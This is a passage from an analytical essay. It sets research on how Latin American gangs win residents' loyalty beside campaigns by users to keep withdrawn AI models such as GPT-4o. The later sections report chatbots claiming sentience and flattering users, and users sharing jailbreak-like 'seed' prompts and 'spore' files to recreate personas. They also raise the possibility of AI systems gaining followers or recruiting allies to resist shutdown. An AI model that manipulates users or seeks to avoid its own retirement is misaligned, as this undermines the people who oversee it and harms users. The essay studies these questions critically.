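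Fear can also change who takes part in a survey. In *Favelas’ Residents Perceptions about Public Security and Policing in Rio de Janeiro*, Magaloni, Melo and colleagues describe an earlier door-to-door survey of about 6,000 people in five favelas in 2015 and 2016. Another 376 residents agreed to take part but withdrew after learning more about the subject. Interviewers cited the length and difficulty of the questionnaire, but above all residents' fear of answering questions about the police and drug trafficking. In Cidade de Deus, daily gunfights led the team to move its interviewers close to the main roads, where residents were more willing to talk. Opinions may therefore be hardest to collect from the people living deepest inside gang territory.

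Four of these favelas had a permanent police unit. Among their residents, 46% wanted it to stay, 15% wanted it to leave and 38% did not know. The undecided share was 22% in Batan and 43% in Rocinha. Batan's residents were about twice as likely to think the unit had ended criminal groups' control, so they had less reason to fear giving an opinion. But Rocinha's residents also had reason to be unsure about the unit, since police there had tortured and killed a resident, Amarildo de Souza, in 2013, so a "don't know" could reflect fear or real uncertainty.

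To reduce the problem, Blattman and colleagues interviewed people in private. They also tested whether people told the truth about paying the combo, which the researchers expected to be one of the most sensitive questions. The test used randomised response, in which each person flips a coin in private and the result determines whether they should answer honestly.

In a common version, each person flips a coin. Anyone who gets heads says "yes" whatever the truth is, and anyone who gets tails answers truthfully. Suppose 61 out of 100 people say "yes". About 50 of them got heads, so the other 11 come from the 50 who got tails, which suggests that 22% of people pay. Nobody can tell why any one person said "yes", so a truthful "yes" carries little risk.

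By this method, 22.6% of Medellín's businesses paid the combo, compared with 19.4% when interviewers asked directly. For households the figures were 6% and 7.8%. The differences go in opposite directions and could easily be due to chance, so people do not seem to have hidden their payments much.

The team also tried a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless activities, the other half see the same four plus the sensitive one, and each person reports only how many apply to them. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.7, about 20% of people do the sensitive thing. This method hides individual answers, but it makes the estimate much noisier because people also differ in how many of the harmless activities they do. The results in Medellín were too noisy to add much.

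Respondents answered 85% of the questions about the combo and 90% of those about the state, which suggests a little reluctance to discuss the combo. But the coin flip tested answers about payments, not trust. Someone may admit paying a fee that half the street pays but still hesitate to call the combo unfair. Randomised response could work for a question such as "Would you warn the combo that police were coming?", which is much closer to what leaders mean by loyalty.

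Splitting the sample can help too. Magaloni and colleagues gave different residents different versions of four questions, and apparently nobody noticed. A researcher could describe a popular proposal to everyone, tell only half of them that the local gang supports it, and see whether that makes the proposal more or less popular. This avoids asking anyone what they think of the gang.

### Reliance on order

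None of these surveys measured loyalty in the sense of a willingness to protect a group without fearing it. The Medellín questions covered trust, fairness and satisfaction. A resident could trust the combo to recover her motorbike, think its fines fair, and still tell an anonymous hotline where it keeps its guns. The Rio surveys covered the police and fear, but not whether anyone would help a trafficker.

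The answers do show a good deal of tolerance and reliance. People who still had doubts about removing the combo worried about who would keep order afterwards. In Medellín, 54% did not agree that they would be better off without it, yet its average score for trust was barely above "a little". Security was also among the leading demands of 4,471 favela residents across Brazil (Cardoso, 2026, *Security, housing, health lead favela resident’s demands*).

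People should rely on a gang less when it stops keeping order, and we see a hint of this in the four Rio areas. Support for raids was 20% among people aged 18 to 29 and 32% among those aged 50 to 69. In group discussions with only 79 people in total, older residents complained that armed groups now recruited younger members and observed fewer limits. One said that in the past "there was fear, but there were more rules." Older people may also mind raids less because the police stop them less often.

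## What police and state programmes do to gang rule

Latin American governments have occupied gang neighbourhoods, raided them, improved their public services and imprisoned huge numbers of gang members. Similar operations have had very different results, partly because when police drive out a gang that kept order, residents lose that order unless the police can replace it.

### Occupation: Rio's Pacifying Police Units

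For decades, Rio's police mostly entered favelas to fight and then left. In 2008, ahead of the 2014 World Cup and the 2016 Olympics, the state began to station officers there permanently in Pacifying Police Units, or UPPs. Special forces first took each area in an invasion the government had announced in advance. A few months later, newly trained officers moved in, chosen because they were not used to the old methods. Some commanders ran football and karate classes, and others had their officers settle quarrels over noise and rubbish. The programme eventually put more than 10,000 officers into about 160 favelas.

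Magaloni and colleagues argue that the results depended on how criminals had ruled each place before. They classify criminal rule by whether a group fights the police or colludes with the state, whether it looks after residents or abuses them, and whether a rival contests its territory. This gives five types:

- **Insurgent.** The group fights the police and looks after residents, as the Comando Vermelho did in its headquarters, Complexo do Alemão.
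- **Bandit.** The group fights the police and abuses residents. The researchers put the Comando Vermelho's other favelas here.
- **Symbiotic.** The group bribes the police and looks after residents, as the Amigos dos Amigos faction did in Rocinha.
- **Predatory.** The group works with state officials and squeezes residents for money, as the militia did in Batan.
- **Split.** Rival groups fight over the area, as in Cidade de Deus.

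Rio publishes no crime figures for individual favelas, so the researchers mapped more than 22,000 homicides and fatal police shootings from 2005 to 2015 by address. They then compared how monthly killings changed after a UPP arrived with how they changed over the same period in favelas without one. In simplified form, they estimated

y = τB + δ(U × R) + γt + λ + e

y is the number of killings per 100,000 residents in a month. B marks the months of the initial invasion, so that its violence does not count as an effect of the UPP. U marks the months after the unit arrived, and R is the type of criminal rule, so δ gives a separate effect for each type. γt lets each area have its own trend, λ covers permanent differences between areas, and e is random variation. The full model also accounts for citywide changes from month to month.

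On average, killings by police fell by 1.13 per 100,000 residents a month. Magaloni and colleagues describe this as a drop of roughly 40% in one part of the paper and 45% in another. Homicides did not clearly change. The next table sums their published estimates for each type. For comparison, the monthly averages across the whole sample were 1.23 police killings and 3.83 homicides.

| Type of rule before the UPP | Change in police killings | Change in homicides |
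| --- | --- | --- |
| Split | −2.07 | −1.79 |
| Bandit | −1.42 | −0.48 |
| Predatory | +0.31 | −0.97 |
| Symbiotic | +0.05 | +1.00 |
| Insurgent | +0.58 | +0.89 |

Split and bandit areas, home to about 60% of the people the programme covered, became safer. The evidence for bandit areas comes mainly from a fall in police killings, since the fall in homicides there was small compared with its margin of error. In Batan, extortion fell. The police made things worse where a gang had kept order and looked after residents.

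Residents' accounts help explain the pattern. Rocinha's drug boss, Nem, bribed police and judges and punished thieves. Police arrested him without firing a shot when they took the favela, but residents later complained that nobody controlled the robbers and rapists, and rival gangs fought in the streets. By 2018 the Comando Vermelho had taken over. In Alemão, traffickers ambushed UPP officers, the police sent in more heavily armed units, and the gunfights killed several residents, including a ten-year-old boy on his doorstep. In Providência, by contrast, residents who recalled traffickers burning people alive on suspicion of spying spoke more kindly of the police.

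Residents' willingness to accept the police differed in the same way. In a survey of four favelas, 75% of respondents in Batan said the UPP should stay, compared with 56% in Cidade de Deus, 37% in Providência and 27% in Rocinha. Daily gunfights kept interviewers out of Alemão, so the survey leaves out the place where the programme probably went worst.

Officers' behaviour also affected whether residents wanted the police unit to stay. About 13% of respondents said police had invaded their home, and 15% said police had killed a relative or friend. People who reported either were more likely to want the unit gone, whoever had ruled before. In Alemão, few residents volunteered information to officers they saw as an occupying force. One woman there accused the UPP of charging residents for permission to hold parties, as a militia might.

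The estimates held up under several checks. Comparing killings just inside and just outside UPP borders gave broadly similar results, and a test that assumed units had arrived three to nine months early found no effect. A harder problem is that the types largely coincide with particular places. All the insurgent favelas are in one area, and the predatory ones are all in a single cluster of four. The programme may have gone badly in Alemão because the gang there was popular or because it was the best-armed in the city, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. The classification is also coarse, since it treats every Comando Vermelho favela outside Alemão as a bandit regime unless a rival contested it, although Barnes found that the faction's gang in Parque União was gentle for most of three decades.

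The state did not send its Pacifying Police Units (UPPs) where criminals treated residents worst. Only four of the 112 militia-held favelas in the study received one. About two-thirds of the units went to areas held by Comando Vermelho, whose gangs shot at police and burned buses. Magaloni and colleagues think governments should start with groups that prey on residents, because driving those out is most likely to make people safer.

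Between 2008 and 2013, killings by police fell by more than 68% and homicides by 40%, though the UPPs were not the only cause. Police killings then rose, to 1,127 across the state in 2017. A social programme meant to accompany the police ran out of money after a couple of years. Gangs also moved to other parts of the city, where middle-class residents noticed the crime, and the state lost its commitment to the programme. The army occupied Maré in 2014 to prepare for a UPP, but the UPP was never set up.

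### The raid on Alemão and Penha

Alemão received eight UPPs in 2012. By 2025 it was a Comando Vermelho stronghold that police visited in force and then left.

On 28 October 2025, more than 2,500 officers entered Alemão and the neighbouring Complexo da Penha. Police said they wanted to capture criminal leaders from Rio and other states who were operating from there, according to *Um ano depois, mortes da Operação Contenção ainda são investigadas* (Abdala and Bojunga, 2026). The raid was part of Operação Contenção (Operation Containment), which had begun months earlier. The state government said the operation was meant to stop the Comando Vermelho from expanding its territory and to dismantle its finances and logistics.

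Police say their units pushed gang members uphill towards a wood, where the elite battalion BOPE had formed a "wall". The operation, the deadliest by police in Rio's history, has killed 117 people whom the state called suspects and five police officers, the last of whom died in hospital in November. Human Rights Watch's *Rio Police Undermine Public Safety* (2025) notes that two of the 117 were children. The state reported six injuries among the public, and the organisation argues that almost 20 deaths for each injury raise the question of whether police meant to kill rather than arrest.

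If the raid was meant to break the Comando Vermelho's control of the area, it failed. Police seized 122 weapons, including 96 rifles, but did not stay. A month later, Human Rights Watch wrote that the group's hold on the area was as strong as ever. Human Rights Watch campaigns against such raids, but the news magazine Veja reported the same on the first anniversary (Monteiro de Barros (2026), in *Um ano após megaoperação, Alemão segue sob domínio do Comando Vermelho*).

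It is still unclear how most of the 117 died. Police say they died in exchanges of fire, while residents and relatives reported torture and executions. Abdala and Bojunga write that prosecutors had questioned 255 officers, 61 people arrested in the raid and 45 relatives of the dead, without reaching a conclusion. The prosecutors' experts flagged a shooting at close range and a decapitation, but nobody could examine the scene. The officers' body cameras recorded about 4,000 hours of video, with long gaps. The authorities blamed flat batteries, but prosecutors found that officers had also deliberately switched off or covered several cameras.

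By June 2026, prosecutors had charged 27 officers with crimes that included keeping seized rifles, stealing car parts and invading homes. The number had risen to 28 by the operation's first anniversary, when mothers of the dead protested in Penha (Brito (2026), *Um ano após megaoperação na Zona Norte, famílias cobram respostas*). An international NGO criticised the investigation the same day (Diario de Pernambuco (2026), *ONG internacional aponta falhas na investigação da Operação Contenção*).

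A resident who knows where a gang hides its guns has less reason to report them if officers may keep the rifles or a raid may harm her street. A shopkeeper in Penha told the community newspaper Voz das Comunidades that he had seen nothing like the October 2025 operation in more than 25 years of trading there, and that he still worried about another (Melo (2026), in *Prestes a completar um ano, megaoperação na Penha e Alemão*). Most residents whom Redes da Maré surveyed in four such areas opposed raids. If Barnes is right that raids push a gang to treat its neighbours better, a raid that leaves the gang in place could strengthen its ties with them, though nobody has measured this in Alemão since October 2025.

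The state may return to occupation, as Melo reports that Rio's governor-elect, Douglas Ruas, plans to occupy areas under faction control permanently. If the UPP results are a guide, this would help most where gangs are fighting each other and least in Alemão.

### Services without police

Medellín's city government tried to compete with the combos without using police. Blattman, Duncan and colleagues helped to design the programme and tested it with a randomised experiment, reported in *State-Building in the City* (2026). They and the city chose 80 sectors in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods, each with up to ten blocks and 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They matched the sectors in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to the programme, which ran for 20 months from April 2018.

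Each of the 40 chosen sectors got its own full-time liaison, a young professional who took complaints to city offices, organised events and trained local leaders to settle disputes. Normally one liaison serves an entire comuna. Officials also held two meetings a year in each sector and a weekend street festival where every agency explained its services. A task force dealt with residents' requests. The programme cost about US$27,500 per sector.

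The researchers expected the biggest gains where the state was weakest, since it had the most room to improve there. To measure how weak it was beforehand, they asked roughly three community leaders in each sector whether the state or the combo handled 14 kinds of problem. At the end, they surveyed residents about both the state and the combo.

On average, the programme changed almost nothing. Residents' trust in the state did not rise relative to their trust in the combo, and they did not think the state dealt with more of their problems. Most barely noticed the extra activity, although the share who had seen city staff rose by about 8%. But the effects differed sharply between the half of sectors where the state had been stronger at the start and the half where it had been weaker.

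| Outcome | State stronger at the start | Combo stronger at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residents noticing or joining city activities | +16% | −12% |
| Trust in and satisfaction with the state | about +10% | no change or a slight fall |
| Reported crimes and emergency calls about disorder | −40% | no change |

The city seems to have promised more than it delivered in sectors where the state was weaker. Liaisons logged about ten large events a month in both kinds of sector, so the difference probably lay in everyday work and in whether city agencies followed up on requests. Implementers reported little interference from gangs. The researchers suggest that a city may need some minimum presence before it can deliver anything, or that badly organised neighbourhoods cannot hold officials to their promises. Either problem could create what they call a "neglect trap", in which politicians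 who want quick results keep investing where the state already works.

*Gang rule*, by the same team, reports that legitimacy declined in the weaker sectors. The 2026 paper more cautiously describes the effects there as null or possibly negative. The split leaves only about 20 pairs in each half. The researchers had first planned to divide the sectors into quarters, which would have been too small to tell them much. They had committed in advance to looking for such a difference, which makes it more credible, but the result was the opposite of what they predicted and rests on one experiment.

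The programme did not reduce gang rule anywhere. J-PAL's *Contesting Criminal Gang Governance in Medellin* reports that combos provided as many services as before even where the city did best. Combo members told the researchers they saw the liaisons as harmless and worried mainly about the police. This fits the border study, in which combos governed more on blocks closer to police stations and city security offices.

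Where the city kept its promises, people may have become more willing to work with it. One liaison recalled residents saying, "We have never been this close to anyone in authority before". The fall in emergency calls could mean less disorder or less willingness to call, but less disorder is more likely because trust in the state rose in the same places. The survey had no question about whether residents would report the combo.

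### Mass imprisonment in El Salvador

El Salvador has gone furthest towards removing gangs altogether. In March 2022 the government declared a state of emergency that suspended due process, and it has been arresting suspected gang members since. The legislature, which President Nayib Bukele's party dominates, extended the measure for the 55th time in September 2026, when arrests had passed 93,000, according to La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 68 people in the country. A single trial of 564 alleged members of Barrio 18 began at the start of December.

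El Salvador's arrests largely ended gang rule. According to *How Bukele's War on Gangs Transformed El Salvador* (Muñoz, 2026), they severely weakened the gangs and became a model for other countries. *From World's Most Dangerous Nation to Safest in the Americas* (Delgado, 2026) cites BBC figures of 6,656 homicides in 2015, or 106.3 per 100,000 people, and 82 in 2025, or 1.3 per 100,000. Comparing these two years overstates the crackdown's effect, because killings had already fallen sharply after the gangs' 2016 pact. The homicide figures are also disputed (Prensa Libre, *¿El país más seguro del mundo?*, 2026). Still, residents no longer pay extortion or risk death by crossing a gang border.

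Bukele had 88.1% approval and 8.7% disapproval in a December poll for the newspaper La Prensa Gráfica, and most supporters gave security as their reason (Muth (2026), *Latest poll results in El Salvador*). His approval was 87.8% in a July poll by the university UCA (Benavides (2026), *Así ven los salvadoreños a Nayib Bukele*) and 94% in an October poll by CID Gallup (Diario El Mundo (2026), *Bukele aprobado por el 94 % de la población*).

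Fear could inflate these numbers, as it can in surveys about gangs, but it is unlikely to explain most of the support, because people have good reason to be grateful that the gangs have gone. BBC reporters met people who were relieved, but also residents who were afraid to criticise the government and mothers who said their sons were in prison without evidence (Prensa Libre, *El miedo ahora es otro*, 2026). Muth, who writes a newsletter on the country, says that almost everyone has a story about a wrongful arrest, but that people also vividly remember living under the gangs. In the December poll, only 3.1% named arbitrary arrests or human rights as Bukele's main failure.

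Muth also cites documented reports of torture and deaths in badly overcrowded prisons. Critics in La Nación's *El Salvador* describe the emergency powers as a whip to use against anyone who opposes the president. People in El Salvador's poorer neighbourhoods used to live under both the gangs and the state, and now live under the state alone, with few ways to challenge it.

The gangs had little support because they had taken a great deal from residents and given little back, which Blattman and colleagues link to the lack of drug corners to protect. Residents therefore lost little when the police removed the gangs, unlike those in Tivoli Gardens who believed that Coke fed them.

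This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because researchers could not safely ask Salvadorans about the gangs before 2022, so nobody knows how much support the gangs had. The method also made local support matter less. Police who do not have to prove a case do not need neighbours to testify, so their silence protected the gangs much less than it would have under normal law. Anyone who wanted to protest against an arrest had reason to fear being arrested too.

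### The trade-off

Blattman and colleagues think the best way to weaken gang rule in Medellín is to reduce the gangs' illegal income, for example by legalising marijuana or treating addiction. They note that prosecutors credit part of their victory over the American mafia to the slow decline of its main businesses, such as loansharking and illegal lotteries. But they say this approach involves a "terrible policy trade-off", because if drug income is what makes a combo keep order, cutting it also removes the combo's reason to behave well.

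In their model, with the illustrative numbers used earlier and state governance at 2, cutting a gang's drug rents from 100 to zero lowers its governance from 6.05 to 4.50. The real change could be worse, because the model leaves out violence and extortion, and a gang that loses its drug income may demand more money from shopkeepers. A campaign that turned residents against the gang could have the same result, since a gang that has lost its neighbours' goodwill gains less by treating them well.

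More policing may lead a gang that keeps its drug corners to govern more in order to protect them. Prosecuting extortion may also do little to end gang rule, since many combos, as Medellín's street gangs are called, would govern even if they could not collect fees. The researchers expect better public services to make residents better off, partly because a gang that feels threatened has more reason to behave, but the gang may also end up stronger and more respected.

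This argument rests on a model and on comparisons between a few places. El Salvador's gangs are the main example of gangs that had little drug income and treated people badly, but they also differed from Medellín's in their history and in their war with each other. No city has cut a gang's drug income and measured how it treated residents afterwards. A poorer gang would probably also be smaller, which might limit the harm.

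Supporters of crackdowns can reply that the trade-off applies only to gangs that survive, so a government that locks up nearly all the members does not have to worry about how the rest will behave. On this view, the order a gang keeps is a poor reason to leave it in place, because the gang can withdraw it at any time and residents have no say. Supporters can also point to growth in construction and tourism in El Salvador, although ABC News' *El Salvador's economy takes off after crackdown on gangs* (2026) adds that many people are being left behind. And they can say that Rio's raid failed because the police left afterwards.

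The reply is strong for El Salvador but weaker for cities with a large drug trade, where customers will remain after the arrests and somebody will want to sell to them. J-PAL makes this point about Medellín, where demand for drugs and illegal loans is high. São Paulo also had a large drug market, and the PCC grew there as the state imprisoned more people. El Salvador's gangs were also poor, whereas the Comando Vermelho could lose 96 rifles in one raid and still control Alemão a year later.

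## People who defend AI systems against withdrawal

To remove a gang, a government has to find its members, but a company can withdraw an AI system just by no longer offering it. Since 2023, users who relied on withdrawn systems have protested, switched to other systems and tried to rebuild the old ones.

Some people who defended an AI system against withdrawal were attached to it, much as people are to a friend, and others depended on it for their work. A person can be attached to a system without depending on it, and the reverse, and neither means that they would break a rule to keep it.

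### Replika and Soulmate

In 2023 the maker of Replika, an app that gives each user a chatbot companion, removed its erotic role-play feature. The app kept running, but many users reacted as if their companion had died, according to a case study by Raffaele Ciriello and colleagues summarised in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Users described grief and betrayal, and saw the change as a moral wrong rather than a product update.

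Soulmate, another companion app, shut down. The researcher Jaime Banks found that its users spoke of the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death. Those who thought their companion could be moved tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it existed only inside the app mourned it. People who can take a companion elsewhere have less reason to protest against its maker.

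### GPT-4o's removal and return

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Its answers were warm and sometimes too flattering, and in April 2025 the company withdrew an update that had made the flattery worse.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. At the launch demonstration, staff had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Within hours, thousands of people posted petitions and protests, many under #Keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the model came back only for paying subscribers.

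OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The company therefore attributed the complaints to both dependence on the model and attachment to it.

Attachment was the more common of the two in public posts. Lai collected 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August, and two researchers read them all. They found attachment in about 27% and practical dependence in about 13%. Nearly half of the posts about dependence also expressed attachment. One user, who had worked with GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business, called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Another had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

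The second user could not move Rui to another company's chatbot, because to this user Rui was GPT-4o. Lai thinks this is why so few posts discussed leaving ChatGPT. If the companion exists in only one place, its users have to persuade the company that controls it.

Many users were also angry at having no choice. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6%. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were not significantly more likely to mention grief or friendship. Lai concludes that taking away choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. However, 31 posts are too few to establish much, and people who already think in terms of rights may be quicker to say that a company forced a change on them.

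The sample came from only 381 accounts, and people write public posts for effect. Someone who wrote that she could not stop crying may have been exaggerating, or less upset than a user who posted nothing.

### The final retirement

The dispute continued after the model's return. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system could switch users from the model they had picked to a different one in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. In November, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon".

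On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its stated reasons were that most usage had moved to newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The organisers of the petition *Save GPT-4o* disputed this figure because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically. But OpenAI counted people who chose GPT-4o, so anyone who kept selecting it should still have been counted, though some may have given up. The organisers' stronger objection is that free users could not choose it at all. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

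Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, put ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so 0.1% would be about 190,000 people choosing GPT-4o every day. Far fewer campaigned for it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting was heaviest around the February retirement, well after the successful August protest.

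This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. The earlier removal had come without warning and affected people who were using the default model, whereas by February most had switched to other models. The two weeks' notice did not calm the remaining users, and it may have given them time to organise.

Software developers could still use a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets programs call a model directly. But Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT, which left only older snapshots. OpenAI will remove those on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

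### What the campaigners wanted

Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts by their reasons and demands. About 40% of the readable posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Only 11% mentioned personal support with work and daily life or a history of working together.

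Roughly half of the readable posts made a demand, and a post could make up to three.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop changing how the model behaves | 21% |
| Let users control which model they use | 20% |
| Stop portraying users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% |
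| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model or let people run it themselves | 4% |
| Compensate users | 1% |

The most common demand was for accountability, which a company could meet without bringing back the model. Probably only a small minority thought of GPT-4o as a being with its own interests, since the 12% who raised rights and welfare include people who posted about the rights of human users.

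These percentages are provisional. Wu has checked the sorting of reasons against other models and one human reader on a sample of 200 posts, with moderate agreement, but has not yet run the same checks on the demands. Accounts also average nearly ten posts each, so a few very active people could account for much of any category.

Researchers disagree about how far to take the complaints at face value. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT models, treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the newer models were worse. It did not find that the newer models had lost their empathy. But a writer who has spent a year learning how to get good work out of one model loses something when that model is withdrawn, even if its replacement scores just as well on a test.

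### Other retirements and other companions

OpenAI retires models often. It credited GPT-4o's users with helping to shape GPT-5.1, then retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users who had switched to it from GPT-4o had to switch again within a month. In November 2026, the company set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 while rolling out GPT-6.2. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that fans called the change painful and the replacement inferior.

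OpenAI also plans to retire ChatGPT's older voice modes on 11 December. One angry user told TechRadar, in *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’*, how much the product mattered. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) argues mainly that customers depend on the old mode for work, education and accessibility. It also asks OpenAI to preserve the "original character" of each voice. Such protests seem to have become a normal part of replacing a popular product, and so far they have been limited to petitions and complaints.

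Character.AI, a service for talking to chatbot characters, restricted its use by minors and went bankrupt in 2026. Less is known about how its users reacted. Protest would probably achieve less there than at OpenAI, because a company that fears losing subscribers can bring back an old model, but a bankrupt one may not have the money to keep anything running.

Nobody knows how many people are attached to a chatbot strongly enough to protest. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyses posts from the main Reddit forum for people with AI companions, which had more than 27,000 members. One member had announced an engagement to a chatbot called Kasper. The membership figure could overstate or understate how many people have AI partners, because some members may not have one and many people who do will never join. Wu also cites interviews with 18 Replika users and a 12-week study of 25, in which such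 relationships generally grew gradually. People who begin by using a chatbot for ordinary tasks could therefore become attached to it later.

### Adele Lopez's "Spiral Personas"

Some users campaign on behalf of the AI itself, rather than just to get a product back. Lopez went through hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand to find out what these people were doing. Lopez calls the characters that the chatbots took on in these conversations "Spiral Personas" because their writing was full of spirals and talk of recursion.

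Typically, a user reported in about April 2025 having "awakened" a chatbot, almost always ChatGPT and probably GPT-4o. The user then posted long manifestos that the chatbot had written about its own consciousness, and stopped posting about their old interests. By the summer, some users were posting almost nothing they had written themselves.

Many of them started projects:

- They shared "seeds", prompts meant to produce a similar character in other people's chatbots. When Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, about half worked.
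- They saved "spores", files that describe a character in enough detail to recreate it in a new chat or on another company's model.
- They set up forums and websites to spread the ideas in the manifestos.
- They campaigned for AI rights, and often asked for the same ones.

The spores matter most when a model is withdrawn, because a user who has one can try to bring the character back after the company retires the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described ordinary GPT-4o users trying something similar in the days before its retirement.

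Lopez observed that activity cooled in August 2025, around the time OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and that many people in these communities grieved for the model. Lopez thinks the #Keep4o campaign could teach later models that this tactic works. Lopez considers it most likely that the pattern emerged without anyone planning it and that the characters are usually not malicious, but does not rule out a deliberate attempt by AI systems to gain followers and prevent their own retirement.

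The evidence cannot support that last possibility. Lopez worked from public posts and only a few transcripts, so it is often unclear whether the user or the chatbot first suggested a project. Searching Reddit for strange cases also does not show how common they are. The two large samples of #Keep4o posts don't suggest that such users led the campaign, since the posts were mostly about friendship, choice and OpenAI's conduct.

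There is better evidence that chatbots encourage the belief that they are conscious. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. The rate for ordinary users is probably much lower, because the study covered only people who reported harm.

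### Altruism or parasitism

Lopez compares the harmful cases to parasitism, in which one organism lives at another's expense, often without intent. A commenter on the essay objected that it hardly mentions what the users believe. If they think a conscious being is in trouble, posting odd manifestos to help it is, in the commenter's view, misguided altruism. The commenter compared the essay to a description of Christians that covers their buildings and how they quote the Bible but leaves out that they think the Bible is true.

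Lopez agreed that many users act out of kindness and curiosity, but replied that chatbots had also given them an inflated sense of their own importance. Lopez had tried to write that most cases were harmless, but "found that I couldn't honestly say that."

People who defend a chatbot because they believe it is conscious might stop if they no longer believed this. Those who enjoy being the chosen partner of a new kind of mind have a reason to keep believing it, and might look for another chatbot if they lost the first.

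*Persona Parasitology*, a reply to Lopez, keeps the comparison with parasites but argues that the underlying ideas are what spread and the character is only a symptom. A character could then be sincerely friendly while the ideas behind it spread in ways that harm users. The essay predicts that distinct variants will develop, such as one suited to long private relationships and another to getting people to post online. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against the theory. The blogger nyxwrites (2026), in *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"*, praises the fieldwork but rejects two of Lopez's main claims.

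### How the makers have responded

OpenAI responded to the first protest by giving GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and letting users adjust a chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Yet it had also presented GPT-5 as an improvement over GPT-4o because it produced less "unhealthy" emotional reliance. It is hard to restore warmth while reducing reliance, since some of the warmth that users wanted back was probably what they had come to rely on.

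Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so the company could run an old model again. It also interviews models before retirement and keeps a record. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the whole process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic's reasons for the policy include the loss to users who value a particular model and possible risks to the models' welfare.

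A stored model is little comfort to someone who wants to talk to it now. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models public again but sets no date. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but he still wanted practical ways to give people some access to old models.

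Some campaigners want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights. Anyone with enough computing power could then run the model, and neither the company nor a government could easily withdraw it. This would satisfy users who miss a companion, but also remove the main way to deal with a model that turned out to be dangerous.

### Whether anyone has broken a rule

None of these episodes shows people breaking the law to keep an AI system running. The campaigners posted, signed petitions, cancelled or threatened to cancel subscriptions, and built imitations. The organisers of *Open Source GPT-4o*, who describe the model as a lifeline for neurodivergent users, even urged supporters to file complaints with the US Department of Justice under disability law.

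The most serious allegation is that users sent OpenAI employees death threats that included the model's own words. It appears in *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an Effective Altruism Forum post drafted with AI assistance. Threats meant to stop the model's retirement would be a case of people breaking the law on its behalf. But the post mentions the threats only in passing, so it is poor evidence of who sent them or what they wanted.

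Smaller breaches are better documented. Lopez describes users who kept posting their chatbots' manifestos after moderators shut them down. Most of the seeds resemble jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot past its maker's restrictions. AI companies generally forbid these, so people who share them are breaking a rule for the sake of a chatbot character, although they usually risk only losing an account.

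Public posts are unlikely to reveal anything worse, since someone planning to steal a model's weights would not announce it under a hashtag. Wu's categories don't include lawbreaking, so Wu might have counted a call to leak the weights as a demand for preservation.

GPT-4o's users had little opportunity to protect the model by breaking rules. It ran on OpenAI's computers, so users could not hide it or keep it running, whereas a resident of a gang's neighbourhood can hide a wanted man. Their restraint in February 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what they would have done if the model had been on a computer in their own homes and someone had come to take it away.

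## Whether an AI system could win the protection that gangs win

GPT-4o's users could do little more than ask OpenAI to reverse its decision. Some writers on AI risk expect later systems to have more powerful protectors. They worry that a system could recruit people to help it avoid shutdown, or that institutions could, without any scheming, come to need AI too much to switch it off.

### Recruited allies

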